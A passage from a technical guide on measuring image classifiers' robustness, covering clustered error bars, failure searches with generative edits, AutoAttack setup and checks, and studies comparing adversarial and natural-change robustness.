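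Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they test several cows from each herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$D=1+(k-1)\rho$$

Here $k$ is the number of versions per photograph and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same photograph. Dividing the number of predictions by $D$ gives the effective sample size. With $k=20$ and $\rho=0.5$, $D$ is 10.5, so 10,000 predictions give as much information as about 952 independent ones, and the margin grows to 1.8 points.

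The tester can avoid guessing $\rho$ by calculating one flip share per photograph and treating these 500 shares as the data. In the example, their standard deviation is 0.206. Dividing by $\sqrt{500}$ gives a standard error of 0.92 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. The same method works for the other scores.

| Score for classifier A | Value | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
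| Accuracy under change | 84.2% | ±2.7 |
| Absolute drop | 5.8 points | ±1.8 |
| Flip rate | 9.0% | ±1.8 |
| Worst-of-20 accuracy | 68.0% | ±4.1 |

Such corrections are often large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test for language models that had many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases.

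**More photographs or more changes.** At a correlation of 0.5, extra versions of the same photographs soon add very little.

| Photographs × versions | Predictions | Effective sample | Margin for a 9% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 500 | ±2.5 |
| 500 × 5 | 2,500 | 833 | ±1.9 |
| 500 × 20 | 10,000 | 952 | ±1.8 |
| 500 × 100 | 50,000 | 990 | ±1.8 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 10,000 | 3,333 | ±1.0 |

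To plan for a margin $h$, the tester needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)\,D}{k\,h^2}$$

photographs. A margin of one point at a 9% flip rate takes about 1,650 photographs with 20 versions each, or 1,890 with five. The second plan needs 240 more photographs but fewer than a third as many predictions. Many versions per photograph are still worthwhile for worst-of-$k$, for separate results on each change, and for estimating the failure rate of individual photographs.

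### Resampling by image

The bootstrap gives intervals for scores without a simple formula, such as the mCE:

1. Draw 500 photographs at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 versions of each photograph together.
3. Calculate the score for this new set.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

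Drawing individual predictions instead of photographs would bring back the false margin of 0.6 points. If the collection contains bursts of nearly identical photographs, each burst should also be drawn as a unit.

This interval accounts only for the choice of photographs. Kalita and Singh also resampled the model configurations and random seeds, because their conclusions concerned more than one trained network. The interval also does not account for the choice of changes. When Kalita and Singh ranked their configurations by a consistency score based on one change instead of all six, the rankings agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings). With three changes, the average correlation was 0.68.

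### Comparing two classifiers

Classifier B's accuracy under change is 2.5 points higher than A's. If each accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points and we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.4^2+1.4^2}$, or 2.0 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 6.4 points, so B might be worse than A.

But both classifiers saw the same images, and they will often find the same photographs difficult. Miller recommends calculating the difference separately for each test item and then averaging. With correlation $r$ between the two classifiers' scores, the standard error of the difference becomes

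$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If $r$ is 0.8, this is 0.89 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 4.2, which is good evidence that B is better on this mixture of changes. The comparison requires the same photographs, changes and random seeds for both classifiers.

Miller's sample-size formula shows how many photographs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

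$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-photograph differences. In the example $s$ is about 20 points, so the tester needs about 490 photographs to detect a difference of 2.5 points and about 3,100 to detect one of 1 point.

The more classifiers you compare, the more likely it is that one will seem better than another by chance. Ten classifiers make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies standard corrections for this across all the pairs, including those the user might not have reported.

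### When nothing fails

If a classifier makes no errors in $N$ independent draws, the standard error formula gives zero, which is clearly wrong. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an exact upper limit for side effects in small medical trials. A true failure rate $p$ produces no failures with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% limit:

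$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If 300 draws produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. The two-sided interval used above for label audits is stricter, so it required about 370 images for the same limit.

The draws must be independent, as they are with 300 photographs given one random change each, but not with 15 photographs given 20 changes each. If all 300 changes are made to one photograph, the limit applies only to that photograph. The limit covers only random draws, so a search for failures may still find one.

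### A reporting checklist

1. Name the classifier, its exact weights and the software version.
2. Give the number of photographs, where they came from, and the number of versions of each.
3. List every change with its range, probabilities and severities, and say whether each photograph received its own random draw.
4. Report accuracy on the originals and on the altered images, with the drop in percentage points.
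5. If you report a flip rate, say whether the comparison is with the original or the previous frame, and separate harmful flips from corrections.
6. State $k$ for any worst-of-$k$ score, and put the average beside it.
7. For normalized scores such as the mCE, name the reference network and include the raw errors.
8. Show results for each change and severity, as well as the average.
9. Calculate intervals by photograph, and report the number of photographs next to the number of predictions.
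10. Compare classifiers on the same altered images, and say how many comparisons you made.
11. If nothing failed, give the upper limit instead of a rate of zero.
12. Give the share of altered images that lost their label, and say whether the scores correct for it.
13. Publish the table of individual predictions, so that others can calculate the scores you left out.

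## Searching plausible changes for failures

A tester can make several plausible variants of each photograph and keep the one the classifier handles worst. Every picture in the test may still look ordinary, but the error rate then depends on how extensively the tester searched as well as on the classifier.

### Ways to search, and what each one needs

The simplest search is worst-of-k, which tries k random changes to an image and needs only the classifier's predicted class for each. If the classifier also returns scores, the tester can keep the change with the highest loss even when none of the changes causes an error.

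A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values, and it too needs only the classifier's predictions. Each new parameter multiplies the number of predictions. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of rotations and shifts took 775 predictions per image. Adding blur, brightness and contrast at five values each would raise that to 96,875.

A gradient search avoids trying every combination. Write $z$ for the parameters of a change $t_z$, such as the angle and the two shifts. The tester starts from a random $z$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

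$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(t_z(x)),y\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and after each step the program moves $z$ back into the allowed range if necessary. The search requires access to the classifier's gradients, and the change must respond smoothly to its parameters. Mirroring doesn't, because an image is either mirrored or not. The search can also stop at a small peak in the loss while a larger one lies a few degrees away, so starting from several points helps.

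With a surrogate model, the tester searches for difficult images using a classifier they control, then tests other classifiers on those images. This suits a commercial service that charges per query, since the target classifier labels each final image only once. But the search can find only weaknesses that the surrogate and the target share.

### Rotations and neighbouring video frames

Engstrom and colleagues ran the classic grid search, over rotation angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift, and it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3%. A gradient search over the same three parameters found far fewer failures. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images helped somewhat. Training on the worst of ten random draws helped more, as did taking a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each test image, but neither removed the problem.

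Newer models may be less sensitive to rotation, which wasn't among the most harmful changes in Saxena and colleagues' tests of vision-language models. However, those tests didn't include a search for the worst angle, so trying a grid of angles might still reveal many failures.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, searched among changes that occur naturally between nearby video frames. They picked one frame from each video and took up to ten frames before it and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts reviewed 71,660 pairs of frames and rejected about 19% because of a wrong label or a clear change in position, blur or background. This left 3,139 sets of similar frames, 1,109 from the ImageNet-Vid dataset and 2,030 from YouTube-BB.

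A classifier counted as correct on a set only if it was right on every similar frame. By this measure, the median accuracy of more than 45 classifiers fell 16 percentage points on the first collection and 10 on the second, compared with their accuracy on the original frames. The second figure seems too low, because in the paper's individual results for YouTube-BB, more than 40 models lost between 13 and 19 points and only three lost less than 11.

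Earlier work by Gu and colleagues on YouTube-BB found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% over the same time span. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their stricter measure. Poorly matched frames explain little of the drop in their study. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid, the drop was 16.2 points before the human review and 14.6 after.

These results are for classifiers from 2019. In the 2021 conference version, Shankar and colleagues added CLIP, whose accuracy fell only 6.1 points on ImageNet-Vid (from 95.3% to 89.2%) and 6.7 on YouTube-BB. They also trained a ResNet-50 on the worst frames. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Vid fell by a similar amount, 6.4 points, but was only 36.2% on the original frames.

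### Selection with a surrogate in the Goldilocks Zone study

Rotations and video frames leave the scene almost unchanged. In November 2026, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, applied the same kind of selection to the content of the scene. For an image labelled "dragonfly", their method works like this:

1. Start with the caption "a photo of a dragonfly".
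2. Ask a language model, GPT-6 Luna, for ten edited captions. Each adds another object or creature, changes a visible property of the dragonfly, or changes the setting. The class name has to stay, and the style may not change to a sketch or cartoon.
3. Measure each caption's perplexity with a second language model. Perplexity is high when a sequence of words is improbable, and the program discards captions that score 80 or more.
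4. Generate one picture from each remaining caption with SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model.
5. Run an object detector, Owl-ViT, and discard the pictures in which it finds no dragonfly.
6. Give the rest to a ResNet-50, the surrogate, and keep the picture with the highest loss.
7. Use the winning caption as the start of the next round, with its edit locked in. Three rounds give pictures with one, two and three edits.

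The original photograph contributes only its label, so the results are new pictures of the same class and not altered versions of the photograph.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested eight other classifiers on datasets of objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. These included a ConvNeXt, several vision transformers and three CLIP-type models not trained on these datasets. They report that accuracy fell by about 45% but don't say whether they mean percentage points. Training methods that help against pixel-level attacks or ordinary distribution shifts did not significantly improve a ResNet-50's results.

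A smaller experiment with four ImageNet classifiers shows how much depends on the number of edits and on the generator.

| Mean accuracy | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0% | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3% | 40.5% | 21.3% |

After one edit, changing only the generator moves the score by up to 16 points. Two experiments with apparently the same standard settings also gave different results after three edits, 24.0% and 31.6%.

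#### The comparison with LANCE

LANCE, from 2023, also edits captions but starts from a real photograph and tries to preserve the rest of it. LANCE doesn't select images by their loss, so Sivakumar and colleagues made the comparison fairer by adding a version that keeps the LANCE edit with the highest surrogate loss. Their own images were harder to classify on most datasets after one edit and much harder after three. All three rounds took 1.68 minutes, compared with 19.35 minutes for a single LANCE edit.

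The three-edit result compares three accumulated changes with one, so the one-edit comparison is more informative. Even in that comparison, a harder test isn't necessarily better, because LANCE keeps most of the photograph, which makes it easier to attribute an error to the edit.

#### How many of the errors are real

As a control, the study included pictures generated from the plain, unedited caption. Accuracy on these was no more than 1% lower than on real photographs, and sometimes higher, so the general look of generated images can't explain the large drops. But a generator may distort an object only when the caption asks for several things at once, and this control doesn't test for that.

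The object detector is a weaker safeguard. Seven people checked 699 pictures generated without the detector as a filter. The detector's results matched their judgments on 521. It rejected 99 pictures that did show the labelled object and passed 79 that didn't. The paper reports a score of 84% for the detector, but calls it recall (the share of pictures with the object that pass) in one place and precision (the share of passed pictures that show the object) in another.

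Roughly one in seven of the pictures that passed the detector lacked the object they were supposed to show. The counts are compatible with 84% being either the detector's precision or its recall. If it is the precision, about 494 pictures passed, and the 79 without the object make up 16% of them. If it is the recall, about 599 passed and the share is 13%, but then the detector caught only about one of the 80 pictures without the object.

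The share of pictures without the labeled object is probably higher in the final test, because the surrogate selects for high loss, and a picture without a dragonfly will usually have a high loss for the label "dragonfly". If five candidates each have an independent 15% chance of lacking the object, 56% of such groups contain at least one picture without it. Not every such picture will be selected, but an audit of randomly chosen pictures can't show how many were.

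A second problem is that the added object may have a category of its own. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the search with six surrogates and looked for the edits that were hardest for all six. The most common was adding a hot-air balloon, which accounted for 569 pictures. On these, three classifiers not used in the search were 11.9 points less accurate than on other variants of the same source images. "Balloon" is an ImageNet category, so answering "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon is defensible, even though it counts as an error. This may partly explain the drop, which the researchers see as a shared weakness. Of the three kinds of edit, adding another object or creature also lowered accuracy the most, as would be expected if classifiers were naming the added object.

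Some of the scenes aren't plausible either. In the first round, the language model is told to suggest edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible". In later rounds, it is told only to add a "highly distinct element" that further distracts from the object. The perplexity filter can't make up for this, because it measures whether the wording is probable, and fluent English can describe an impossible scene. In the paper's main example, the final picture shows a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. A failure on that picture is weak evidence that a classifier would fail on photographs of dragonflies. The pictures with one edit are the most relevant to naturalistic testing.

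It is also unclear how much selecting the hardest edits lowered accuracy, because the study gives no accuracy for edits chosen at random from those that passed the filters. It lists 54,008 one-edit pictures for 9,950 ImageNet photographs, more than five per photograph, although the method keeps only the hardest. If the reported accuracy covers all of these pictures, the one-edit results involve little selection and are closer to an average case than one would expect from the method.

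### Steering the generator with the classifier's errors

The Goldilocks method generates pictures and then selects among them. Other methods use the classifier's gradients while the diffusion model is generating each picture.

*SD-NAE* changes the meaning of one word in a caption. Stable Diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method adjusts the numbers for the class word, such as "lion", in 20 gradient steps that raise the loss of a ResNet-50. Of 200 attempts, each starting from a picture that the classifier got right, 43.5% produced an error. Adjusting the starting noise instead worked in 10% of attempts, and adjusting the representation of the whole caption worked in 20%.

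If the numbers for "lion" move too far, the picture may no longer show a lion. A penalty on the distance can limit this, but the researchers could often omit it when they used few steps. To make the pictures easy to judge, they chose ten unambiguous classes from those on which the classifier was at least 90% accurate. The 43.5% therefore applies to unusually clear categories, and some of the pictures were still "absurd and far from natural".

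*NatADiff*, presented at ICLR 2026, blends in features of a wrong class. It steers the diffusion model towards images that match a caption naming both classes, such as "banana and burger", and that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. To avoid an ordinary pixel-level attack, it averages the classifier's raw scores over several transformed copies of the picture before computing the gradient. Faint pixel patterns are sensitive to rotation and cropping, so the averaging reduces their influence and favours visible features.

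The table shows how often classifiers were wrong on images made to fool a ResNet-50. For the last two rows, the method picked a wrong class similar in meaning to the true one.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 5.3% | 2.9% to 10.9% |
| Pixel-level attack (PGD) | 99.4% | 4.4% to 11.8% |
| Diffusion with classifier guidance only | 99.9% | 29.7% to 44.3% |
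| *NatADiff* | 99.3% | 45.3% to 72.1% |

The pixel-level attack hardly affects the other classifiers, while many *NatADiff* images fool them too. However, the comparison has no row for unguided images from the same generator. Classifier guidance alone makes changes that are hard to see. Such changes barely transfer in the second row, yet the other classifiers still get 30% to 44% of the classifier-guided images wrong. Many of these errors probably come from the generator's ordinary output. If so, the search accounts for only part of the 45% to 72%.

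The labels need checking as well, because a caption that names both classes can produce a picture of both. Poor image quality can also inflate success rates. *NatADiff* reports an average success rate of 73.2% with a large vision transformer as the surrogate and random wrong classes as targets, but acknowledges that visible artefacts raised it.

Both methods need access to a classifier's gradients, while the Goldilocks search needs only a surrogate's loss. All three are slower than ordinary augmentation. *SD-NAE* takes about a minute to produce a 128-by-128-pixel image, and *NatADiff* takes about 103 seconds per image.

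### Searching for combinations and concepts

A developer can't tell what to fix from a single misclassified image. Two methods from 2026 search for a description of the conditions under which a model fails.

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful combinations of ordinary corruptions. For images, they used speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at one of five levels or switched off, which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations. They applied each combination to the same 10,000 small ImageNet photographs and measured how much accuracy fell and how similar the images remained to the originals. They wanted to find the Pareto front, the set of combinations for which more damage is possible only by altering the images more.

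The search starts with 110 random combinations of changes. It mixes and slightly alters the better ones, keeps a varied selection of the best trade-offs, and repeats the process. It needs only the classifier's accuracy under each combination and doesn't use gradients.

To check the search, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 combinations. With SSIM as the similarity measure, the front contained 27 combinations. Eighteen of these used more than one corruption, so testing each corruption separately would have missed two-thirds of the front. With KID, which compares whole sets of images, the front also contained 27 combinations, but 23 used more than one corruption. The choice of similarity measure therefore partly determines which failures count as important.

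The search reduces the amount of testing only modestly at this scale. Across image, text and code tasks, finding the whole front required testing between 36% and 89% of all combinations. The researchers also tuned the search on the same tasks they used to evaluate it, which probably made it look somewhat more efficient than it would be on a new task. With only 1,296 combinations, it may be simpler to test them all. Their program also adds noise before blur, which weakens the noise.

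*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches for concepts that make a model fail when they are changed. A person writes a tree of features that shouldn't affect the model's output, such as the colour and type of the vehicle ahead. A diffusion model edits one feature at a time, and the program records which edits cause a failure. A vision-language model then compares the failing images with their originals and identifies the differences, which guide the next round of edits.

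One experiment used a driving model that shouldn't accelerate when a vehicle is directly in front. Changing that vehicle's colour to green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for changing it to a truck. Teal, which wasn't in the original tree, also caused failures. Green trucks caused failures in only 25.5% of tests, so combining harmful features doesn't always raise the failure rate. The other models were an object detector and a program that labels regions of Martian terrain, so the method has yet to be tried on ImageNet-style classifiers.

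Automatic checks indicated that 93.4% of the edited images still met the conditions of the test, and manual inspection of the lowest-scoring group suggested that the checks were too strict. On average, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. But Mozumder and colleagues had already excluded several combinations of rule and feature in which the initial edits caused no failures. This makes sense when looking for weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be across all the planned edits.

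### What a searched failure rate means

If people confirm the label, a single failure shows that the classifier can be wrong on that kind of picture. The percentage of searches that find a failure is harder to interpret because, like any worst-of-k score, it rises with the number of candidates. A gradient search or more rounds of edits can raise it further.

A failure rate found by searching cannot be converted into an estimate of failures in use, because the search doesn't measure how often the harmful change occurs outside the test. Reports of such a rate should therefore include the number of candidates per image, the number of rounds and the name of any surrogate model. A search that finds no failures is evidence only about searches of that size and kind.

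The surrogate has to be left out when ranking classifiers, because the images were chosen because it misclassified them. Closely related classifiers may also be at a disadvantage. Among the eight other classifiers in the *NatADiff* table, ResNet-152, a larger version of the surrogate, has the highest error rate, and a large vision transformer has the lowest.

To find out how much a weakness matters, the tester can follow the search with a random test. If the search suggests that the model fails on green vehicles, the tester makes new pictures of green vehicles, without using the model's outputs to choose them, and measures the failure rate. New pictures are necessary because green may have stood out in the search partly by chance. If the model fails on 40% of the new pictures, and 2% of the vehicles it classifies in actual use are green, then green vehicles contribute about 0.8 percentage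 points to the overall failure rate. The 2% figure has to come from records of actual traffic.

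## Running an adversarial test on the same classifier

A standard adversarial test searches only tiny pixel changes, so it is narrower than a search over rotations or scene content. Running it alongside a naturalistic test shows whether a weakness is confined to one kind of change. The comparison is valid only if both tests start from the same photographs and the attack works properly.

### Setting up the attack

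The tester first chooses the pixel limit. Work on CIFAR-10 usually lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale, and work on ImageNet often uses 4/255. Ordinary classifiers lose most of their accuracy at these limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the standard attack suite drove nearly all networks without special training below 10% accuracy, so the study used a milder attack to tell them apart. The tester can instead keep the strong attack and run it at several lower limits, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 steps. The resulting curve of accuracy against limit can separate two classifiers that both score zero at 8/255.

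The standard suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image fails if any of them succeeds:

1. Auto-PGD takes 100 gradient steps that raise the usual training loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, then resumes from the best point so far.
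2. A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 predictions.

An image that the classifier never gets wrong therefore takes 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 further predictions, compared with 20 predictions in the earlier naturalistic example. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened the test by leaving out FAB and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard. That difference is enough to reverse the order of two classifiers with close scores if only one of them gets the shorter test.

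According to *VanillaBench* (2026), that leaderboard, RobustBench, is the most widely used one for adversarial robustness. It lists only networks built to resist attacks, so the tester should also attack an ordinary network of the same architecture for comparison.

Both tests should start from the same unaltered photographs, at the size the classifier receives. In the example pipeline, these are the saved 224-pixel controls. The attacked pixel values should go straight to the classifier as decimals, because storing them at 256 levels rounds away changes smaller than half a step.

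The score is the share of all photographs that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. For each photograph, it helps to record the lowest limit at which the attack succeeds and the share of its naturalistic versions that the classifier gets wrong. If the same photographs do badly on both measures, the classifier probably had low confidence on them from the start, but if different ones do, the two tests have found separate weaknesses.

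### Signs that the attack has failed

High accuracy under attack can mean that the classifier resists small changes or that the attack failed to find the ones that would fool it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed defences. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%.

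One common cause is a gradient of zero. If the right class leads the others by more than about 100 in the raw scores, the softmax probabilities of the other classes are too small for the usual number format. The training loss is then exactly zero, and so is its gradient, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all raw scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single prediction. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the raw scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better. The second loss in their suite avoids the problem by using a ratio:

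$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

A tester can check for failed attacks in several ways:

- **Zeros.** Count the zero entries in the gradient. A large share means that gradient attacks are unreliable.
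- **Disagreement between attacks.** Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, tested a network trained to do well on the worst of several random changes. It kept 33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under another gradient attack with the same number of steps.
- **Weaker attacks that do better.** Random noise, Square Attack or images made to fool another network shouldn't cause more errors than an attack that uses the classifier's own gradients.
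- **A very large limit.** If every pixel value may move by half the full range, any photograph can become the same uniform grey. An attack that leaves accuracy well above chance at that limit isn't working.
- **More steps.** If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the attack hasn't finished. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size could level off too early even over 1,000 steps.

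### Matching an attack with a blur

Comparing a blur and an attack at the same pixel distance would be meaningless. At a sharp edge between a black area and a white one, a mild blur of one pixel raises the black pixels next to the edge to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 77 of 255 steps, almost ten times the usual limit for an attack, although the picture looks only slightly soft.

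In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) measured how far different changes must move an image from the original to reduce accuracy equally. They adjusted each change until it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about ten points.

| Change | Accuracy lost, in points | Mean squared pixel difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 10.2 | 0.02 |
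| Gaussian noise | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.5 | 18.2 |
| Occlusion | 10.2 | 199.7 |
| Wave distortion | 10.2 | 602.6 |

The blur needed roughly 900 times the attack's squared distance, and the wave distortion needed roughly 30,000 times. If an attack could change images by the same distance as the blur, an ordinary classifier would get almost all of them wrong. A blur limited to the attack's distance would be invisible and harmless.

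Gulshad and Smeulders instead match changes by how much they reduce a reference classifier's performance. This works for comparing other classifiers with the reference, but it gives no information about the reference itself, because the reductions are made equal by design. For a single classifier, it is better to report each test on its own scale, using the pixel limit for the attack and the width for the blur, up to the point where people stop recognizing the object.

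### Early evidence on whether the two go together

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested whether classifiers that resist attacks also handle ordinary changes to images better. Their networks are small or old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they explain why the answer depends on the kind of change.

#### Fine detail and broad changes

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gave the clearest explanation. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or pixel noise, and low frequencies carry broad changes, such as a landscape fading in fog. Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each frequency.

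An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or on adversarial images made networks far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Their accuracy on altered images, averaged over five severities, fits this pattern.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
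|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Part of the harm from adversarial training is its lower accuracy on unaltered images. Compared with each network's accuracy on those images, low contrast reduced accuracy by 10 points for the adversarially trained network and 14 for the ordinary one, so only the harm from fog remains (15 points against 6). The result also depends on the score used. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four points, but its mean corruption error was 108, worse than the ordinary network's, which is set at 100. That score measures error relative to the ordinary network's, so it gives great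 weight to corruptions the ordinary network already handled well, such as brightness, where the error rate rose from 5% to 13%.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. It should have risen if frequency alone mattered. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, because these contain most of a natural image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes low-frequency robustness as the less obvious problem, and counts blur as a high-frequency change because it weakens edges.

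#### No correlation, or opposite effects

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, then tested them on images altered in ten ways. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on unaltered ones. The ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks each averaged 0.84 or 0.85.

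The averages are equal, but the scores for individual changes differ widely. In the network trained with PGD, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifts. These gains and losses happened to cancel out, and a different list of changes would have given a different average. It is therefore misleading to call robustness to ordinary changes "independent" of PGD training. The evidence is simpler in the other direction. Training on all ten ordinary changes raised the average score to 0.97, but the score under a PGD attack only rose from 0.00 to 0.01.

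#### Mild adversarial training

The strength of the attack used in training also affects accuracy on corrupted images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had used networks trained at standard limits without checking whether those limits suited corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks at several limits and tested them on the CIFAR-10 version of the common corruptions. Accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. At the higher limit, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images cancelled the benefit.

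This gain is surprising because the corruptions change images much more than the training attacks did, about ten times as much in one comparison. The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best pixel-based adversarial training raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%, while AugMix, which uses ordinary edits, reached 52.3%. The most attack-resistant network is therefore a poor default choice for someone worried about noise and blur.

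#### Rotations against pixel changes

Rotations and shifts gave the clearest evidence of a trade-off. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks on increasingly large random rotations. The networks' predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD attacks. When the researchers instead trained networks on increasingly strong attacks, stability under rotation declined. The pattern held on four datasets, from handwritten digits to small ImageNet photographs, and for networks designed to handle rotation.

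Kamath and colleagues also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in one artificial task. One feature matches the label with probability $p$ and is hard to attack. Many weak features are more accurate together, but small pixel changes can reverse them. If accuracy under attack is at least $1-\eta$, accuracy under random rotation can be at most

$$\frac{\eta\,p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.8$ and 90% accuracy under attack, that limit is 40%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) contains a similar proof for rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker.

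*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple case to show how such a conflict can arise. One class is a grey image with a white dot, and the other is the same image with a black dot, where grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. A linear classifier that uses only the pixel where the dot is fails when that pixel's value changes by 1. A linear classifier that ignores position has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. In an image of 1,024 pixels, an attacker can cancel the dot by changing every pixel by 1/1,024. The theorems apply only to such artificial tasks, though, and real photographs offer a network many other cues.

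#### The comparison of 320 experiments

*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, from 2020, seems to contradict some of these results. It covers 320 experiments on five datasets of birds, cars, animals and other objects, using an attack and six natural changes that each lowered the original network's accuracy by ten points. Adversarial training usually increased the loss from natural changes, sometimes doubling it. Training on natural changes helped against the attack, and on birds and cars it recovered the full ten points lost to the attack.

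The second result is weak evidence about strong attacks, because the attack took ten steps and its limit was so low that an ordinary network lost only ten points. Laugros and colleagues used larger limits, and natural training gave their network almost no protection.

### Current findings

*PRBench*, from November 2025, is a much larger comparison, covering 229 networks, seven datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. It measures both accuracy under attack and the probability of staying correct under random pixel noise. Its main conclusion is that adversarial training improves both, while methods aimed at random noise hardly help against attacks. The results suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise.

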